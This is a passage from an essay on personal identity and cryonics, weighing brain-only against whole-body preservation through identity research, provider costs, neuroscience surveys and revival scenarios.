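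*Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015) surveyed 248 people who had a family member with Alzheimer's disease, frontotemporal dementia, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which gradually paralyses the body but often leaves the mind largely intact. They answered questions such as whether the patient now seemed like a stranger. Relatives saw the most change in identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia, which often damages moral behaviour, and the least in those with ALS. In the statistical analysis, moral change had the most influence on these judgments, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own.

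The ALS result suggests that someone can lose control of most of his body and still seem like himself to his family. But he still has the same body, so the study doesn't show how his family would react if he had a different one.

Other results cast doubt on whether these answers are about survival at all. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), Kevin Tobia gave people two versions of Gage's story. In one, a kind man became cruel after the accident, and in the other a cruel man became kind. The changes were equally large, but people were more inclined to say that Gage was no longer the same man when he got worse. Whether someone survives a change should not depend on whether it makes him better or worse. One explanation is that people expect everyone to be good deep down, so they think an improvement reveals the real man and a decline hides him.

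Ordinary language makes it easy to confuse being exactly alike with being one and the same thing, a distinction Parfit draws. If he paints a white billiard ball red, it no longer looks the same, but it is still the same ball. When friends say that a man is "not the same person" since his accident, they mean that the same man has changed a great deal. In 2018, Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom criticised the research on moral character for this confusion, arguing that it measures how similar people seem over time rather than whether people judge them to be the same person. The wife of a man with frontotemporal dementia may say that she has lost him, but she doesn't usually think that she is legally free to remarry or that a stranger has moved into his room.

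Brownson's likeness to Brown may also influence readers' judgement about who he is. He talks like Brown and knows what Brown knew, which would ordinarily be excellent evidence that he is Brown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* distinguishes what counts as evidence that someone has survived from what survival consists in. Readers who find good evidence that Brown has survived may believe that they have also worked out what his survival consists in.

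Asking whose pain a person should fear tests judgments about survival more directly than asking whether he seems the same. In *Intuitions about Personal Identity* (2010), Nichols and Michael Bruno asked people in general terms what it takes to survive, and people mostly mentioned memories and other psychological features. But when they described an operation that would wipe out a patient's memories and personality, most people still thought the patient would feel the pain that followed. Many of those who then had to choose between the two views kept the view that survival depends on psychological features. Neither view depends much on the body below the neck, since a patient with no memories still has the brain that feels the pain.

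## Whether to preserve the brain alone or the whole body

Shoemaker's readers can assume that the operation on Brown worked, but people who arrange to have their brains stored don't know whether they can be revived, because no stored person ever has been. They also have to consider the cost and how keeping the body may affect the condition of the brain.

### What the organisations do

Cryonics organisations cool a person after legal death until decay practically stops. Song and Dever's *Brain Freeze* describes the usual procedure. If there is enough warning, a team waits near the dying member. Once a doctor declares death, the team keeps the blood moving with chest compressions, cools the body and connects it to a heart bypass machine. The machine replaces the blood with a clear fluid, then gradually replaces the fluid with cryoprotectant, a mixture that contains antifreeze. At a high enough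 concentration, cryoprotectant makes the water in the tissue set like glass instead of forming ice crystals, which crush and tear cells. The body ends up in liquid nitrogen at −196 °C, where chemical reactions that normally take one second take about 48 days.

For head-only storage, surgeons separate the head from the body where the neck meets the shoulders. The brain stays in the skull because the skull protects it and taking it out could injure it, according to the Independent Cryonics Educators Program's *Neuro-cryopreservation*, an explainer from the Arizona organisation Alcor. About half of Alcor's members had chosen this option by October 2022.

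The first head-only patient, in July 1976, was the father of Fred Chamberlain. Fred and his wife Linda had founded Alcor. In *But What Will The Neighbors Think?*, Mike Darwin (1988) recalls that by 1974 he was ready to give up, because the early cryonics societies in New York and California had failed. A colleague then suggested storing only the brain, which would cost far less and could be managed by one person. The Chamberlains had separately reached the same conclusion and had already bought a small container for Fred's father, whose whole body they couldn't afford to store.

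Chemical fixation, an alternative to ordinary cryonics, uses chemicals such as formaldehyde to link neighbouring proteins and turn the brain into a firm gel. This kills the cells by any present standard but holds their structure in place. Brain banks have kept tens of thousands of brains this way for research. Aurelia Song combined fixation with cold storage and won two prizes for preserving the wiring of a rabbit brain and a pig brain. McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Structural brain preservation*, note that nobody has shown preservation of the same quality in a whole human brain. Future Timeline (2026) reports that in newer work, Song's team could trace the wiring of pig brains if they operated within a certain time. They did not recover any brain activity or memory.

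People who choose fixation still have to decide whether to preserve the rest of the body. Sparks Brain Preservation in Oregon fixes the brain or the whole head, while Song's company, Nectome, announced in *Less Dead* that it would preserve the whole body.

### Providers and prices

Alcor's 2022 fee page, *Required Costs and Cryopreservation Funding Minimums*, lists $80,000 for the head and $200,000 for the whole body, of which $115,000 goes into a trust for long-term care. The whole-body price has since risen to $220,000. The table draws on *The Total Cost of Biostasis*, which uses September 2025 exchange rates, and on *Alcor vs Cryonics Institute*, a 2026 comparison. "Standby" means the team that waits for the person to die and then starts the procedure.

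| Provider | Brain or head only | Whole body | Standby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alcor | $80,000 | $220,000 | Included |
| Cryonics Institute | Not offered | $28,000 to $45,000 | $60,000 or more extra, from another company |
| Tomorrow Biostasis | €75,000 | €200,000 | Included |
| Sparks Brain Preservation | $2,800 to $13,600 for established members in most of the US, depending on distance | Not offered | $2,800 a day extra |

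Sparks is cheap because its founder, Jordan Sparks, pays for the procedure and storage, so members pay mainly for staff and travel. *The Total Cost of Biostasis* puts the full cost of the Cryonics Institute for an annual member with standby at about $113,000, more than Alcor charges for a head, although the Institute looks cheaper than Alcor. Nectome offered early customers its procedure for as little as $20,000. A visitor's report, *Nectome all that I know*, calls this a 92% discount, which implies a full price of about $250,000.

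Fortune (2024) put the number of people in storage worldwide at around 500. The Cryonics Institute alone reports 276 patients and about 2,000 members.

### Better preservation for less money

The brain gets a large share of the body's blood flow, so it takes up cryoprotectant sooner than most other tissue. The chemicals are toxic, and in a whole-body case the team has to keep pumping them until the rest of the body has absorbed enough. Darwin cites a calculation by Mike Perry that this exposes the brain to them for roughly 60% longer. Perry, who managed the care of Alcor's patients for nearly four decades, had signed up for head-only storage himself. The Cryonics Society reports that Alcor preserved his brain after his death in 2026.

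A head also cools faster than a body and requires simpler paperwork. According to Alcor's explainer, a whole body needs a permit to cross state lines, which can cause a delay, and delays can damage the brain. When Darwin and his colleague Jerry Leaf started the procedure 30 minutes after a cat's heart had stopped, they found extensive damage to the connections between its neurons.

Cracking is another problem. When tissue that has already turned to glass cools by about another 50 degrees, its parts shrink at different rates and can break. Storage at about −140 °C should reduce the cracking. Alcor received a storage unit of this kind for 14 heads in 2008, but the Cryonics Society's *See the World's First Whole-Body ITS Live!* (2026) reports that the first one large enough for a whole body reached the European Biostasis Foundation in Switzerland only in August 2026. Tomorrow Biostasis was still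 testing it in September.

In *The Case for Whole-Body* (2014), O'Neal and de Wolf answer that a member can get these advantages without discarding the body. A team can preserve the head first and the body afterwards, and Alcor will sign a contract to store them separately. This answers most of the objection about quality, but not the one about cost. O'Neal and de Wolf also expect the advantage of head-only storage to shrink as cryoprotectants become less toxic. Perry's figure dates from 1988, and nobody knows how much a shorter exposure improves the chance of revival.

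Heads are much cheaper to keep than whole bodies. According to Alcor's figures, which mingyuan and Tyre quote, a large container holds up to four bodies, while a container for nine heads loses liquid nitrogen half as fast. When both are full, a head needs between a fifth and a quarter as much nitrogen as a body (Alcor says a ninth, which doesn't follow from its own numbers). Tyre leaned towards whole-body storage but chose head-only storage, largely because of the price.

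Heads are also easier to move. Two people can load several into a pickup truck, whereas a full-sized container weighs almost two and a half tons. Alcor's whole-body members agree that the organisation may keep only their heads if it would otherwise lose them altogether. In the late 1980s a Californian coroner wanted to perform an autopsy on Dora Kent, an 83-year-old woman whose head Alcor had stored. The head disappeared from Alcor's building before the coroner searched it, and Alcor later won a court order protecting the head. Darwin thinks the coroner would have got her body if Alcor had stored it whole.

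### States, traits and hormones

Supporters of brain-only storage accept that other organs affect the mind. They argue that these organs affect passing states, while the brain holds long-term memories and lasting traits. If they are right, a new body could restore those passing states.

Suppose a patient man develops an overactive thyroid at 50. He grows restless and snaps at his children. His doctors restore his usual hormone level, and he becomes patient again. The treatment supplied no information about him except, at most, the right level of one hormone. So whatever made him patient must have remained elsewhere while he was ill, most plausibly in his brain. If he revived in a body with a healthy thyroid, he would be in much the same position as after his treatment.

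The economist Tyler Cowen has cited hormones from organs such as the gut as one reason to doubt that cryonics would work. If a woman's stomach released so much ghrelin, the hunger hormone, that she couldn't concentrate by noon, a replacement stomach might release less. She might then eat less and concentrate better, but she would still remember her grandmother's cooking and whom she likes to have lunch with. Doctors already alter the gut's influence on the brain when they transplant bacteria from one person's gut to another's, and people still regard the patient as the same person.

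The argument is weaker for lifelong conditions, such as an overactive pancreas that makes a man irritable whenever a meal is late. Supporters answer that he could take diazoxide, a drug for this condition, and would probably be glad of the change. That may well be true, but they are then classifying his irritability as a state because a drug or a new organ could remove it. If "state" means anything that comes from outside the brain, the claim that other organs affect only states is true only by definition.

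A safer claim is that most of what the other organs contribute is a matter of levels, which a new body could match if they were known. Preserving the whole body has an advantage here, because future doctors could examine the patient's original pancreas and ask him whether he wanted one like it. If only his brain were preserved, they might have to rely on medical records or his memory of how hunger felt.

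### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

Brain-only storage also works only if the brain's structure holds memories after all activity has stopped. There is some direct evidence that it does. Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients wake with their long-term memories. These brains are still alive, however, and preservation alters the tissue much more than cooling does.

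Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024. Of these, 33 had published on the physical basis of memory, and 279 came from the abstract lists of a computational neuroscience conference. About 71% agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the connections between neurons and the strength of those connections. Only 46% agreed that someone could in principle read a particular memory from a complete, static map of a brain, and 32% disagreed.

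The researchers then described an animal's brain successfully preserved with fixation and cold storage. They asked how likely the brain was to hold enough information for various purposes. One was whole-brain emulation, a computer copy that reproduces the brain's inner workings closely enough to behave like the original.

| What someone might do with the brain | Median estimate |
|---|---|
| Decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
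| Build an emulation with the animal's memories, using recordings of brain activity only from other animals of its species | 40% |
| Build one with recordings from that animal's own brain as well | 62% |

Respondents disagreed sharply, with the answers behind the 41% figure clustering around 10% and 75%. Memory specialists gave a lower median than the conference group, 30% against 50%, though the difference could be due to chance. The median respondent expected the first emulation of a human brain around 2125.

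These estimates assume perfect preservation. A person who dies at night and isn't found for hours would have much worse prospects. Only 12% of the memory specialists and 7% of the conference group responded, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so people with strong views on cryonics had no special reason to reply. Kendziorra works for the European Biostasis Foundation and so has an interest in the result.

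The survey had no question about whether a revived person would need their own body. The closest question was about what else, besides a static map of the brain, someone might need to read a memory. About 37% of respondents chose information about the signals the brain receives from the senses and sends to the muscles. A stored body could show where the nerves ran, but not what signals they carried.

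### What the rest of the body might record

O'Neal and de Wolf offer a version of Pascal's wager. If the brain is enough, brain-only and whole-body patients both survive completely. If it isn't, only whole-body patients do, so storing the whole body is never worse and may be better. The argument works only if the brain is preserved equally well either way, which they stipulate, and it leaves out the price.

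They also argue that preserving only the brain might not be enough. Identical twins have the same DNA but different fingerprints, and often different heights, so DNA doesn't determine every detail of a body, and perhaps not every detail of its nerves. A body regrown from a patient's DNA might therefore not fit the brain exactly, and might feel wrong even if it worked.

Darwin calls a broader version of this worry the Stradivarius objection. Someone can copy the outline of a famous violin and still miss whatever makes it sound as it does, and the body might likewise have subtle properties that matter to who a person is. Darwin admits he can't answer this with complete confidence, but he points out that patients with severed spinal cords or several transplanted organs generally remain recognisable as themselves. He adds that the brain remembers what the old body was like, so a revived person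 could ask for adjustments.

Some worries of this kind have turned out to be unfounded. In the 1980s Paul Segall of the American Cryonics Society suggested that adult cells might have lost some of the genes in the embryo, which would make it impossible to regrow a body from a stored head. Scientists have since cloned mammals from adult cells, beginning with Dolly the sheep. Other such worries may still turn out to be justified.

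Preserving the body might also help technicians repair a damaged brain. O'Neal and de Wolf call the body a crude backup of how a person lived, since it shows what they ate, how active they were and which injuries they had. They argue that this record could be useful even though the brain holds memories, because technicians could repair a brain without being able to read it, much as someone could reattach a computer's loose wires without knowing what information it held.

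A preserved body seems a poor guide to the missing parts of a damaged brain. A runner's worn knee shows that she ran, but not which friend ran with her or how the neurons that held that memory were connected. Diaries, photographs and recordings would preserve far more of her life at almost no cost. The body would be most useful for learning things she never knew about herself, such as an undiagnosed illness.

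### Dancers, athletes and musicians

A violinist's skill depends on both her hands and her brain. O'Neal and de Wolf accept that she would still be the same person with a new body, but think that relearning her skills could be extremely frustrating. They also argue that identity depends partly on what a person values, so a bodybuilder who left his body behind would lose his life's work, while a philosopher who dislikes his body may lose nothing he cares about.

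Much of a trained skill is probably in the brain, which plans and times the movements. The spinal cord also does some learning by itself, mainly through changes to reflexes and pain. The muscles and joints matter too. For example, a pianist who woke with shorter fingers would have to change how she played.

Whole-body storage may not spare her this effort. According to Darwin, cooling with present methods breaks a whole-body patient's spinal cord in several places. Her doctors would have to repair the cord and much else, and she might need months of physiotherapy before she could tell whether her old hands were better than new ones. Storage at −140 °C may reduce the breaks, though nobody has shown that it prevents them.

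For people who would regard life in another body as a poor substitute for life in their own, as a dancer might, the best reason to keep the body is that they want it. The fact that most people would accept another body gives them no reason to change their minds.

### Replacing everything at once

Most of the evidence that organs are replaceable comes from people who lost one or two of them. Someone who receives a new hand can watch it move and compare its sensations with those from the other hand. A stored brain would lose its eyes, ears, skin and organs together, and might have nothing familiar left to help it interpret the new signals.

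The usual reply is that the brain is laid out in an orderly way. Neighbouring points in the field of vision activate neighbouring points in the visual cortex, and the parts of the brain that handle touch and movement have similar maps of the body. A surgeon or programmer who understood these maps would know roughly where each nerve fibre should connect, even without the original eyes or hands. The brain can also adapt. Surgeons already redirect part of a healthy nerve to do the work of a damaged one, and patients learn to use it.

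This reply is more convincing for sight and touch than for the internal organs, because the brainstem maps the organs only roughly. It also assumes that whoever revives the brain will understand it far better than anyone does now, though any plan for revival assumes this.

Robert White's work with monkeys, whose heads lost every nerve connection to a body in one operation, comes closest to a test. White told Darwin that the animals still showed responses they had learned beforehand, such as blinking at a sound. If he was right, at least some simple memories survived. But the heads kept their own eyes and ears and received no unfamiliar nerve signals from their new bodies.

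### The body needed at revival

A revived brain would need some kind of body, whether the person had chosen to preserve the brain alone or the whole body. McKenzie and colleagues describe two proposals for revival and call both highly speculative. One is to repair the preserved brain molecule by molecule and bring it back to life. The brain would then need blood, oxygen and hormones, as well as nerves for sensing and moving. Alcor's explainer suggests keeping the repaired brain in fluid while a new body grows around it. Darwin considers transplanting the brain into a clone that had grown without most of its own brain, which would raise ethical problems.

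Darwin argues that any technology able to repair billions of damaged neurons could also grow a body, so the lack of a body would not prevent revival. This is plausible for a body that merely works, but it's less clear that knowing how to repair cells would be enough to match a particular person's nerves and hormones.

If preservation improves enough to cause little damage, Alcor expects repairing the original body to become easier than growing another, so it advises even its head-only members to arrange enough money for whole-body storage. Darwin accepts this argument for a young patient with a single curable disease. But most people who enter storage are old, with several failing organs, and replacing their bodies could be easier than repairing them.

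The other proposal is emulation, in which technicians would slice and scan the brain, reconstruct its condition before the damage, and run it on a computer with a robot body or a simulated one. Like the vat that Cosmelli and Thompson describe, the program would have to respond to the brain's commands as a body does. One participant in *Cryonics and the importance of body to cognition* thinks it obvious that simulating a body would be much easier than simulating a brain. Another points out that what matters is how much people differ because of their bodies rather than their brains. If the differences are small, a standard body might be close enough.

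Whether an emulation could be conscious is a separate dispute. According to *Biostasis* (2024), one side holds that reproducing what the brain's parts compute is enough, while the other holds that the hardware must also interact physically as neurons do. Damasio and Seth would doubt that even this is enough, since both connect feeling to living tissue. Anyone who agrees with them should prefer revival by repair to emulation. That may affect the choice of preservation method, because repairing a chemically fixed brain would also mean undoing the links that fixation adds between its proteins. McKenzie and colleagues consider this well beyond present technology, though the main proposals for molecular repair assume it would be possible.

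### Weighing the two options

The decision depends partly on whether storing the body makes the brain's survival less likely. Suppose the brain has a 5% chance of surviving in a usable state if the organisation stores it alone, and a 4% chance if it stores the whole body. These numbers are invented. Suppose also that whole-body storage, when it works, saves everything, while brain-only storage loses some share of the person:

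value of brain-only storage = 5% × (1 − expected share lost)

value of whole-body storage = 4%

The two are equal when the expected share lost is 20%, because 5% × 0.8 = 4%. Below that, brain-only storage is better.

Someone who is unsure how much of herself she would lose with her body can use the expected share. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that she would lose half of herself, her expected loss is 5%. Brain-only storage is then worth 4.75%, and she should choose it. For a dancer who is sure that she would lose a third of herself, it is worth only about 3.3%, so she should keep her body. A person who thinks there is a 25% chance that Olson is right and nobody survives as a stored brain should also keep her body, since brain-only storage is then worth 3.75%.

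The threshold depends only on the ratio between the two chances, so chances of 50% and 40% would still give a threshold of 20%. If keeping the body hardly harmed the brain, so that the chances were 5% and 4.9%, the threshold would fall to 2%, and even a slight attachment to the body would justify keeping it. Preserving the head first and the body separately is an attempt to limit the harm in this way, for members who can afford it. Many can't, and their only realistic choice may be between storing the brain and storing nothing.
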